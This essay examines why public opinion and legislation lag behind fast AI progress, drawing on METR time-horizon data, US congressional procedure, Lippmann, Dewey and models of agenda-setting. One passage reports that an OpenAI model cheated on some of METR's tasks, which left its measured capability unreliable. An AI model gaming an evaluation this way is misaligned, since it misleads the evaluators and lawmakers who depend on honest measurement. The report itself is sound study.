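# Public opinion, legislatures and the speed of AI progress

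## How fast AI, public opinion and legislation move

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain abilities within months, while public opinion and legislation usually take years to change. A few companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and replace them several times a year. Some of these releases bring a capability jump, a marked rise within weeks or months in what the best systems can do. Most voters learn of such a jump later and secondhand. By the time a legislature agrees on the text of a response, the models that prompted it may be out of date. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described this mismatch in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026.

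The central question is whether legislatures can act before angry voters or a disaster force them to. They may be able to, since the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 without being prompted by a large AI disaster.

The gap between technology and law contains at least three delays, which have different causes. Opinion lag is the delay between a change in the world and the matching change in what most people believe or want. It depends on what people hear, whom they trust and how readily they give up what they already believe. Attention can lag even after opinion has changed. Someone may tell a pollster that she now favours strict rules for AI and then not think about it again for a year, because the issue's salience (how much it matters to her compared with other issues) has not changed. Legislators' attention is also limited, since a committee that spends a morning on AI cannot spend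 the same morning on hospitals. Researchers gauge legislative attention by counting mentions, hearings, witnesses and bills. The delay in lawmaking depends on the rules of procedure, the party majorities and who objects.

The delays need not occur in that order, and they don't simply add up. A legislature can hold hearings, and even pass a law, on a subject most voters have never heard of. A majority of voters can also want a law for decades without getting one. So a rapid shift in the polls is only weak evidence that a law is near, and we can learn little about what voters want from a rush of hearings.

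### The time horizon and its doubling time

The best-known yardstick for the speed of AI comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses expert estimates.) It then runs each model six times on every task. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling curve to the results, which one can write as

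p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. The horizon, h, is the value of t at which that chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. Models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so it does not mean that the model can do half of every two-hour job. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

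The growth rate matters more than the level for a comparison with legislation. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure with other METR researchers, found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the measurement with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that March, so the January figures warrant a little caution.

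Several other readings from 2026 sit near four months:

- AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, derives 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, or 4 months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included. Both figures use a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time.
- The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved from an earlier estimate of 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.
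- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months, against an earlier seven.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because AISI and the AI Futures Project both used METR's data. But AISI also has its own set of hacking tasks, on which it estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models then performed well above both trends.

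By the spring of 2026 the measure had reached the limit of its task set. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some of the tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

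The trend in time horizons has held up better than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks took people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

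METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks to the set. The new results appeared in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

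The horizon does not represent every ability. One of the researchers who developed it reported for METR (2026) that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, and that one model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. The writer Ramez Naam is more critical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in those companies' daily work than METR's chart implies, and that the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. If he is right, legislatures have rather more time to deal with AI in messy office work than the headline figures suggest. This is less reassuring for hacking, where a computer can often check whether an attempt worked and AISI's separate tasks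 also show fast growth.

A different measure provides some evidence of a further acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and estimated that the company's scores on a composite index of benchmarks had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR published it on 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes were dominating the news. The estimate therefore had to compete with election coverage for the public's attention.

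### How far AI can move during one bill

A US Congress lasts two years, and any bill that it has not passed by the end lapses. Twenty-four months is therefore about the longest that a single bill can take without starting again. If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows over that period by a factor of

2^(24/d)

If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it doubles six times in 24 months and grows 64-fold. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and grows about 11-fold. Suppose the drafters of a bill have in mind a model with a one-hour horizon, and the president signs the bill 24 months later. The frontier horizon would by then be 64 hours, or eight working days, at the faster rate and about 11 hours at the slower one.

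The result depends heavily on d. METR's 89-day figure would give growth of nearly 300-fold. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours two years later, which works out to a rise of about 180-fold. Two models from one company are limited evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the 64-fold figure is not wildly exaggerated for software tasks.

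A statute that requires companies to report serious incidents may remain quite useful as AI advances, so a law doesn't necessarily become 64 times less useful. A statute that lists particular abilities or sets particular tests may be obsolete before it takes effect, and even the slower trend is a problem for such a law.

### Where a bill in Congress can stall

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill. Members introduce well over ten thousand in each Congress, and only a few per cent become law.

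The bill goes first to a committee. The committees on commerce, the judiciary, science, armed services and intelligence can each claim a part of AI, and in the House more than one may receive the same bill. Most bills end here without a vote. The chair largely decides what the committee takes up, and can stop a bill by doing nothing. If the chair is willing, members hear witnesses, amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, though members of the majority party are usually reluctant to defy their leaders.

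A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor. In the House, the majority's leaders control the calendar and can leave a bill off it, but a bill that comes to a vote usually needs only a simple majority. Passage is harder in the Senate, where 60 of the 100 senators must agree to end debate on most bills before a final vote, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. A single senator can also refuse the unanimous consent that the chamber relies on to save time. This refusal can't block a bill by itself, but it can add days of debate, and leaders often drop a minor bill rather than use that time. A special procedure for budget bills requires only a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on spending or revenue is merely incidental, which would rule out most of what an AI safety law might contain.

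Both chambers must then pass the same text, and a dispute over one clause can hold up the whole bill. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Congress rarely overrides a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If Congress has adjourned and the president leaves the bill unsigned, the bill dies and Congress cannot vote to override.

Signing a bill into law may not end the delay either. Many statutes leave the details to a federal agency, which has to publish draft rules, take comments and defend the final version in court. This can easily add a year or more.

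However, none of these stages has a fixed length. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, a long and contentious law on surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The formal steps can fit into a few weeks when nearly everyone who could block a bill wants it to pass. Much of the usual delay is the time it takes to get a committee chair, 60 senators and a president to support the same text at the same time. Attention affects how long this takes, even though the wait for attention is a separate delay.

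### Cultural lag, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

People have complained for at least a century that institutions trail technology. The American sociologist William Ogburn called this "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He held that tools and machines usually change first, and that the customs, laws and institutions that must fit them change later, after a period of maladjustment. One of his main examples was industrial accidents in the United States. Factory machinery was injuring large numbers of workers by the late nineteenth century, but the states did not adopt workers' compensation laws in earnest until the 1910s. Ogburn contributed the idea that such a lag is normal and that one can date its beginning and end. The lags he described lasted decades, a very long time compared with any of the doubling times above.

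In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma that suggests why acting sooner may not help. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. Once the harms are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Even a legislature that passed every bill in a week might therefore write a law against the wrong danger. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly.

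Lawyers speak of the "pacing problem", a phrase from the subtitle of a 2011 book co-edited by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. It attributes the difficulty to the legal system itself, because statutes stay as written until someone amends them, and the legislatures and agencies that could do so work slowly. In *We need to address the 'pacing problem'*, the law professor Kevin Frazier applies the idea to AI and stresses the speed of adoption. He writes that electricity took 30 years to reach a tenth of American households and the internet about five, while ChatGPT seemingly spread around the world in about five weeks. The last comparison is loose, as it gives no share of households. He argues more convincingly that the lobby against regulating a technology grows larger and better paid as businesses come to depend on it more. He proposes that Congress pass more laws with expiry dates, which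 is close to Collingridge's advice.

None of these ideas is a theory of public opinion. The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem would apply even to a government that never held an election. Ogburn counted customs and beliefs among the things that lag, but his theory does not explain how millions of people form a view about something they cannot observe for themselves. The journalist Walter Lippmann published a book on that subject in the same year.

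## Lippmann's account of why public opinion arrives late

Walter Lippmann (1889–1974) wrote a column on American politics for more than three decades and for much of that time was the country's most influential journalist. In 1918 he wrote propaganda leaflets for the US Army, which taught him how easily a few people can shape what many believe. He returned to the subject in *Public Opinion* (1922), *The Phantom Public* (1925) and *The Public Philosophy* (1955). His explanation of why public opinion arrives late is spread over all three books, and he never set it out as a single argument.

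### The islanders of 1914

The opening chapter of Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922), *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, describes an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914. No telegraph cable reached it, and the British mail steamer called once every sixty days. In mid-September the whole colony went to the quay to hear the verdict in a French murder trial. The captain told them instead that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. During that time the islanders had gone on treating one another as friends.

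Lippmann thought that nearly everyone in Europe had been in the same position for a shorter time, perhaps six days or six hours. As late as 25 July people were making goods they would never be able to ship. He called the picture of the world on which people act a pseudo-environment. Their actions have effects in the real world, which is how they find out the picture was wrong. A merchant who ships goods into a war zone soon learns of his mistake. Someone who merely holds an opinion may go a long time before anything contradicts it, and most political opinions are of this kind.

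The islanders' delay had one cause, the time it took for news to travel, and it ended when the captain spoke. Most delays last longer because people fit what they hear into patterns they already have. In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann called these patterns stereotypes, meaning any ready-made idea of what a thing is like, not only prejudices about groups. For the most part, he wrote, "we define first and then see". Faster delivery would not help someone who hears the news the same day but interprets it as something familiar.

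Legislators have pictures in their heads too. One morning in September 1919, several US senators read in the *Washington Post* that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast on British orders. Senator Knox demanded an investigation. He and a colleague were soon discussing whether a marine's death would have meant war, before anyone had established whether the report was true.

### A public that appears in the third act

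Three years later, in *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) was gloomier. He compared the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who knows the play concerns him but can't quite stay awake. He did not think voters were stupid, but they have livings to earn and children to raise, and while they watch one public question a thousand others change. He admitted that he couldn't keep up either, though watching politics was his job. He thought better schooling would not solve this, because new problems appear faster than teachers can master them.

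Lippmann divided people into insiders, who deal with a problem directly and know its details, and outsiders, who can only support or oppose the insiders. Everyone is an insider on a few matters and an outsider on the rest. Officials, companies and unions settle most questions among themselves. When they fail and a crisis follows, the public takes a side rather than working out a solution, usually by backing the party out of power against the one in power. Lippmann compared the public to a theatergoer who arrives midway through the third act, decides who the villain is and leaves before the end.

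If Lippmann was right, the public's role makes it act late. People who take an interest in a problem only once the crisis is obvious can't demand a law in time to prevent it.

But if the public ignores most questions, insiders can pass a law on an obscure subject without waiting for voters to notice it. Lippmann thought this was the normal way of doing things. He made an exception for novel and confusing disputes that existing institutions can't handle. These end up before the public, although it is badly placed to judge them. He thought outsiders could still ask useful questions about a proposed rule without understanding its substance, such as whether it contains a procedure for settling what it means, whether people can amend it by consent, and whether they will get fair notice of a change. A voter could apply these tests to an AI bill without knowing how a model works.

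### Inertia and the veto

The third book is the main source for the idea that opinion moves too slowly. In a passage on inertia in the chapter "The Malady of Democratic States", Lippmann writes that "the movement of opinion is slower than the movement of events." Club Troppo's *Understanding the present by listening to the past* (2023) reprints the chapter. According to Time's review of the book, *The Mandate of Heaven*, Lippmann began writing it in 1938 and put it aside after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

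Lippmann attributes the delay largely to the size of the public, because a large, scattered population takes longer to inform, persuade and rouse than a handful of people. By the time the majority has caught up with one development, the government should already be preparing for the next, but most people are still thinking about the one they have just understood. As he puts it, "The opinion deals with a situation which no longer exists."

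Lippmann also argues that because opinion is slow, a democratic politician "had better not be right too soon". A mass of people can't write a policy, only answer yes or no to one. On war and peace, he thinks the answer is nearly always no to any change of course. The public refuses to arm in peacetime and, once at war, refuses a compromise peace. He names one exception, the Marshall Plan of American aid to rebuild Western Europe after 1945. Politicians expect this veto, so they avoid raising troubles that lie ahead.

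Lippmann also thought that the public overshoots. He argued that only disaster and hatred of the enemy could rouse voters to fight, and that once roused they would not accept a moderate settlement. He thought this was why the democracies imposed a harsh peace on a disarmed Germany in 1919 and then failed to arm against Hitler.

### The argument in eight steps

Put together, the three books give roughly this argument:

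1. People act on their pictures of the world, and most of what matters politically is out of their sight (1922).
2. News of it reaches them late, and they fit it into patterns they already hold (1922).
3. Changing many minds takes much longer than changing a few (1955).
4. Events keep moving in the meantime (1925 and 1955).
5. So majority opinion usually fits a situation that has passed.
6. Members of the public lack the time and detailed knowledge to judge a question on its merits, so they can only take sides (1925).
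7. When the government proposes a costly change of course, the side they take is usually "no" (1955).
8. Politicians who defy them risk losing office, and most prefer to wait (1955).

Conclusion: democracies tend to change course late, often only after a disaster, and may then go too far.

Public opinion is slow according to steps 1 to 5, ill-informed according to step 6, and obstructive according to steps 7 and 8. People often accept or reject these three claims together, but each could be true without the others. An islander who had not yet heard about the war in August 1914 still had an accurate picture of July, so his opinion was slow but not foolish. In the same month, a rumour spread through Britain that a Russian army was passing through the country on its way to the front, so opinion there was fast but wrong. A slow and ignorant public need not obstruct anything if it ignores the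 subject and leaves it to insiders.

The claim about obstruction has the weakest support. Lippmann lists episodes in which he thinks the public was wrong but doesn't try to count the times it was right. Time magazine objected that he failed to distinguish chronically sick democracies, such as France's, from more vigorous ones. This is a serious objection, because all these democracies have large populations. If some act in time and others don't, the slowness of large populations can't be the whole explanation.

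Lippmann gives a similar example in *The Good Society* (1937), where he traces the path of free trade from theory to law in a passage reprinted by Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2023). Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 and had converted two British prime ministers before he died in 1790. Persuading them was not enough, and Parliament did not repeal the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, until 1846. Most British men and all British women still had no vote then, so mass opinion can hardly have caused most of the 70-year delay.

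### How far behind a moving target

A simple equation makes the claim of slowness more precise. It is only an illustration, with no data behind it. Let E be the true state of events, such as how capable the best AI systems are. Let O be the state that the average person believes in, and T the adjustment time. Then

dO/dt = (E − O)/T

The equation makes opinion move towards events at a speed proportional to the gap between them. What happens next depends on how E behaves.

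Suppose E jumps once and then stays still, as when a war breaks out. The gap shrinks steadily, and opinion eventually catches up. If T is 24 months, half the gap remains after about 17 months and 37% after 24.

If E instead grows by a fixed amount b every month, opinion never catches up. The gap widens until it reaches bT. From then on, O also rises by b a month, so the gap stays constant and the public stays T months behind.

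Now suppose that E grows exponentially at rate k. To find where opinion settles, try O = cE, where c is a constant fraction. The left side of the equation becomes kcE and the right side (1 − c)E/T, which gives

c = 1/(1 + kT)

If E doubles every d months, k is ln 2 divided by d. The two estimates of METR's doubling time in the previous section, four months and seven months, give these results:

| Adjustment time T | O as a share of E, four-month doubling | O as a share of E, seven-month doubling |
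|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 24 months | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 48 months | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With an adjustment time of 24 months, the length of one Congress, the average person would think AI is about a fifth as capable as it really is if capability doubles every four months, and about a third as capable at the slower rate. That fraction stays constant, so the absolute gap grows as fast as the technology. For opinion to reach even half the true level with a four-month doubling, the adjustment time would have to be under six months.

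These figures depend heavily on the form of the equation. Suppose that people learn of events the way the islanders did, all at once but after a fixed delay of 24 months. Opinion today would then match events two years ago. If the level doubles every four months, that is one sixty-fourth of the present level instead of a fifth. In the first version, opinion changes faster when the gap is wider, so the average belief is only about nine and a half months out of date. Either way, people underestimate something that grows exponentially, but we can't use the equation to estimate by how much.

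It also leaves out a good deal that matters to Lippmann's argument:

- T is not a constant. A frightening event can change in a week what years of reports have not, and nobody has measured T for AI.
- Opinion in this equation approaches a rising E from below and never passes it, so the equation can't produce the overshoot that Lippmann described. Nor does it allow for hype, when people think a technology more capable than it is. Lippmann knew that beliefs can run ahead of events: in November 1918 crowds celebrated a false report of the armistice, and several thousand soldiers died before the real one four days later.
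- O is a belief about the world, and what people want is a separate matter. Someone who underestimates AI fivefold may still want strict rules for it.
- There is one average person in the equation, with no parties, no salience and no politicians.

The third omission is probably the most important for lawmaking. A voter can want companies to test AI before they release it without having an up-to-date estimate of what it can do, but she needs that estimate to judge whether a particular test is still useful.

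### Dewey's reply

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but drew a different conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) defined a public as everyone indirectly affected by other people's dealings, seriously enough that someone ought to look after the consequences. Such a public can exist before its members know they belong to it. Dewey thought industry had spread the consequences of people's actions so widely that those affected could no longer find one another. He called this the eclipse of the public and thought better communication could reverse it. He wanted social research that people could understand, a press that presented it well, and more discussion in local communities.

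Dewey treated T as something that institutions can shorten. He could accept that many minds change more slowly than a few, but he disagreed with Lippmann about how far the delay could fall. Lippmann had already addressed this in 1925, when he pointed out that the railways published their accounts and almost nobody read them. He expected that if radio let everyone listen to everything, people would skip the Geological Survey and tune in to the Prince of Wales.

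Dewey has a stronger case against the claim that the public is ill-informed. He argued that the person wearing a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows better how to fix it. Experts who lose touch with the public lack this knowledge, and tend to become a class with interests of its own. But the wearer learns that the shoe pinches only after putting it on. Dewey's point is a good reason to consult people whom AI already affects, but it is much less help to a legislature that wants to act before the harm occurs.

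The word "debate" overstates the exchange between Lippmann and Dewey. Dewey reviewed Lippmann's first two books respectfully, and Lippmann did not publish a reply to Dewey's. The historian Michael Schudson has argued that scholars turned the exchange into a contest between a democrat and an anti-democrat only in the 1980s and 1990s.

### *The Rational Public*

Lippmann's name later became attached to a view harsher than his own. By the late 1960s or early 1970s, scholars nearly agreed that public opinion was volatile, had no coherent structure and made little difference to foreign policy (Holsti (1996)). The political scientist Ole Holsti called this the Almond-Lippmann consensus in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy* (Holsti (1992)), which surveyed the challenges to it. Gabriel Almond had written in 1950 about the public's shifting moods. The view fits Lippmann only in part. He did describe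 violent swings of feeling, but he also thought that public opinion had a lot of inertia between crises and could veto a policy.

The best-known challenge is *The Rational Public* (1992) by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro. They collected more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had asked repeatedly, in the same words, between the 1930s and 1990. Opinion showed no significant change on more than half of them. When it did change, the shift was usually modest and in a direction that made sense given the news.

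Surveys show that individuals know little about policy and often change their answers. Page and Shapiro argue that the public as a whole can still be steadier and more sensible than most of its members, because averaging cancels out much of the individual error. Suppose that each person's answer is a considered preference plus a random error. The typical error in the average of n people's answers is 1/√n of the error for one person, so with 1,500 respondents it is about one thirty-ninth as large.

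This argument is a good reply to the claim that the public as a whole is ill-informed, but not to the claim that its opinion is slow. Averaging cancels only the errors that people make independently, so if everyone's picture of AI is a year old, the average is a year old too. Page and Shapiro recognised the general problem, since they worried about governments and media misleading everyone at once. Their finding that opinion is stable also fits Lippmann's account of its inertia fairly well.

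One part of their evidence does suggest that opinion can move quickly. Opinion on foreign policy, which was Lippmann's own subject, changed faster than opinion on domestic matters, often abruptly after a crisis. Lippmann wrote that the United States spent eighteen months in indecision between the fall of France and Pearl Harbor. But within weeks of the French defeat in the summer of 1940, about two-thirds of Americans told Gallup they favoured conscription, and Congress passed the country's first peacetime draft that September. The indecision was real, since in August 1941 the House voted by only 203 to 202 to extend the draftees' service. Still, although it took another country's defeat to persuade a majority of Americans, they changed their minds in time for Congress to act more than a year before Pearl Harbor.

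### Vietnam

The Vietnam War is the hardest case for Lippmann's belief that officials usually knew better than the public. Officials took the country into the war, and in August 1964 Congress authorised the use of force with only two senators voting against. The public did not veto the change of course. Gallup repeatedly asked whether sending troops had been a mistake. About a quarter of Americans said yes in August 1965, and a majority did for the first time in August 1968. The answers don't distinguish people who wanted to leave from people who wanted to fight harder. Congress did not cut off funds for the fighting until 1973, after the last American combat troops had gone home.

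The war counts against the claim that the public obstructs wise officials, but it supports the claim that opinion is slow, since the majority took more than three years to form. Congress then took five years to act on what most voters had come to think, a delay that Lippmann's theory does not explain. Legislators may therefore take longer to respond to a change in public opinion than the public took to change its mind.

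In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. Each early casualty therefore moved opinion far more than each later one. People seem to have responded to the proportional change in casualties, which the adjustment equation has no term for.

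Lippmann was a prominent opponent of the Vietnam War. A master's thesis, *Walter Lippmann* (1976), describes him as outspokenly critical of American involvement in Southeast Asia as early as 1950. Some scholars also say that Vietnam gave him a better opinion of the public, which would be a major concession from the author of the 1955 chapter. His opposition to the war doesn't establish this, because he could have concluded that the Johnson administration was wrong without concluding that the voters were wise. The case against his theory rests on the order of events and doesn't depend on whether he changed his mind.

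### From war to technology

Lippmann's main cases concern war and peace, and some steps in his argument work differently for a technology, but he did discuss one technology, the car, in *The Phantom Public*. Borrowing Ogburn's idea of cultural lag, he argued that a problem arises when two connected things change at different speeds. Cars were a problem in cities because factories produced them faster than cities could widen streets or train policemen, and because people acquired cars faster than they learned to be prudent. Anyone could see the traffic and the collisions, but adapting to cars took a long time. Lippmann blamed that delay and did not accuse the public of blocking a solution.

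The veto is the step in Lippmann's account that changes most when it is applied to AI. When voters reject a change of course on war, the government carries on as before, which often means doing nothing. With a new technology, private companies are already changing the world, so the government has to act to prevent change. People who dislike change may therefore want a law, and the caution that kept the democracies from rearming in the 1930s could push them towards regulating AI in the 2020s.

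Rearmament also meant higher taxes and conscription, so millions of voters had a personal reason to object. A law that requires a few AI companies to test their models and report accidents places almost no burden on most people, so politicians have less to fear from supporting it before public opinion catches up.

Few Americans had seen the Western Front, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot. That experience may itself create a stereotype, however. Someone who once caught a free chatbot inventing facts has a first-hand picture of AI that may be two years old, and she may trust it more than any newspaper report. Ordinary users also never see the abilities that worry governments most, such as breaking into computer networks. In the thesis *Science and Walter Lippmann*, Palen concludes that Lippmann never solved the problem of the gulf between science and the lay public. Dewey hoped that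 good reporting could bridge it, but that is harder when the subject keeps changing.

AI progress also differs from a war in having no definite end. A war starts and ends on specific dates, so even slow public opinion has a chance to catch up once the facts stop changing. If AI keeps improving at anything like its recent pace, the gap in the equation will never close, even if the public learns a great deal every year.

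For these reasons, the slowness of public opinion is more troubling for AI than it was for war, and the public's veto is less troubling. The companies that would bear the cost of a law may have a veto of their own, because they are few and well informed and can act earlier than the public.

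## Models of how opinion and events turn into law

Lippmann explained why majorities form late, but not why Congress took another five years to act once a majority opposed the Vietnam War. Political scientists have since built several models of how a shift in opinion, or a sudden event, leads to a law. Most of the evidence comes from American politics before 2000, and none of the models was designed for AI.

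Models of lawmaking differ most in their predictions about what follows a jump in AI capability that has harmed nobody. For example, a company might announce a frontier AI system that can break into most corporate networks but that it has so far kept under control. Whether a legislature would respond depends on which model of lawmaking is right.

### The issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans' sense of crisis has less to do with real conditions than with a regular cycle of excitement and boredom. The cycle has five stages:

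1. *Pre-problem.* A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people pay no attention.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* The public suddenly notices, often because of dramatic events such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967. People are frightened, but also confident that the country can solve the problem soon.
3. *Realising the cost.* They learn that a solution would be expensive, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of people.
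4. *Decline.* Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others are simply bored. By now another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. *Post-problem.* Interest stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created during the excitement usually survive.

Downs thought only some problems went through this cycle. The most likely were those that hurt only a minority, had causes that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were not exciting in themselves. Economic conditions do not meet the first criterion because they affect nearly everyone. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints Downs's account, notes that they are a perennial concern in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem, while other issues come and go.

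AI arguably meets the first two conditions but fits the third poorly, because each striking new model can make the subject exciting again. The cycle might therefore repeat every few months instead of running once.

If Downs is right, the hacking model would probably leave AI in the first stage, with worried experts and an indifferent public. He allowed that alarm can begin without a dramatic event, so an announcement might be enough to start it. But the resulting enthusiasm may fade before a bill passes. Downs gave no durations for the stages, so we can't tell from his model whether it would.

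Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea by comparing public concern with how actively the US government created and reorganised agencies in different policy areas. Activity peaked either in the period of greatest public concern or in the one immediately after, which suggests that governments do much of their work on an issue while people are still paying attention. For example, Gupta (2015) points out that Downs's article appeared soon after the first Earth Day, while concern about the environment was rising. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Clean Water Act in 1972, and both laws outlasted the surge of interest. A brief peak of interest can therefore be enough to produce lasting laws, though a new agency or statute isn't necessarily effective.

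### Three streams and the policy window

John Kingdon studied how subjects reach the top of the federal government's agenda. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed congressional staff, officials and lobbyists about health and transport over several years in the late 1970s. He concluded that three things develop largely independently of one another. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes them as follows:

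- In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should deal with.
- In the policy stream, experts and analysts develop proposals. The strongest are well thought out, technically workable and easy to implement.
- The politics stream is the political environment, including elections and other political events.

When all three come together, a policy window opens for a short time. Someone still has to use it, and Kingdon called such people "policy entrepreneurs". They may spend years promoting a proposal while waiting for a problem to attach it to.

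Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a proposal may have to exist before policymakers notice the problem, because attention often moves on before anyone can develop a solution from scratch. Most opportunities to change policy pass before anyone uses them.

A small calculation shows how much a ready bill can matter. Suppose that in any given month there is a 20% chance that AI has policymakers' attention, a 20% chance that the politics are favourable and a 50% chance that a workable bill exists. If these are independent, all three coincide in

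0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02

of months, or about one month in 50. If a bill is always ready, they coincide in one month in 25. These numbers are invented, and the streams are probably not fully independent, since a frightening event can improve the politics as well. But preparing a bill is the part that specialists can do without the public, and in this example it doubles the number of opportunities.

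Kingdon's model gives the most reason to expect action after a harmless capability jump. He thought that officials often recognise a problem from a change in some regular measurement. METR's time horizon could be such a measurement, so an accident would not be necessary. A window can also open in the politics stream, for instance when a new government takes office. The hacking model could therefore lead to a law if a bill were ready and those in power supported it. Otherwise, officials would hold meetings about their concerns but pass no law.

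The model's main weakness is that it is hard to test, because a window is easiest to recognise after a law has passed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis also describe the joining of the streams as setting the agenda, which is an earlier and easier step than getting 60 senators to vote for a bill.

### Punctuated equilibrium

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why most policies barely change for years and then change a great deal at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. *Ideas and Policy Change* describes their explanation as an interaction between the ideas attached to a policy and the venues of political authority, such as committees, agencies and courts.

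In rough outline, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls a subject, and the subject's favourable public image keeps others away. Critics try to change that image and look for another venue that will consider their case. If a committee or court takes it up, the publicity attracts more participants, and each one makes it easier for the next to join. The old arrangement can then collapse within a few years. One of the book's main cases was American nuclear power, whose public image had already become negative before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

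Jones and two co-authors (2003) added an account of institutional friction, meaning the ways that procedures make it harder to turn information into policy. Friction produces long standstills with occasional sudden changes, rather than constant gridlock. Suppose that pressure to change a law grows by one unit a month and that no change can pass until it reaches 24. The law stays the same for two years and then changes by 24 units at once. Without friction, it would have changed by one unit every month and reached the same total after two years.

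If pressure instead grew by four units a month, the standstill would last only six months. Fast AI progress could therefore bring legislation forward if it creates political pressure at the same speed, but the lag in public opinion is a good reason to doubt that it does.

The evidence comes mostly from the distribution of changes. If governments responded smoothly to many small influences, their yearly changes would form something like a bell curve. Real budgets have far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve would. Jones and his co-authors compared 15 American data sets, including budgets, election results and stock returns, to test whether change becomes more abrupt as institutional friction rises. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction increased later in the policy process in the United States,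 Belgium and Denmark. Weible reports that the pattern of many tiny and huge changes also appears in the budgets of about two dozen other countries, including China and Brazil, and in American lawmaking.

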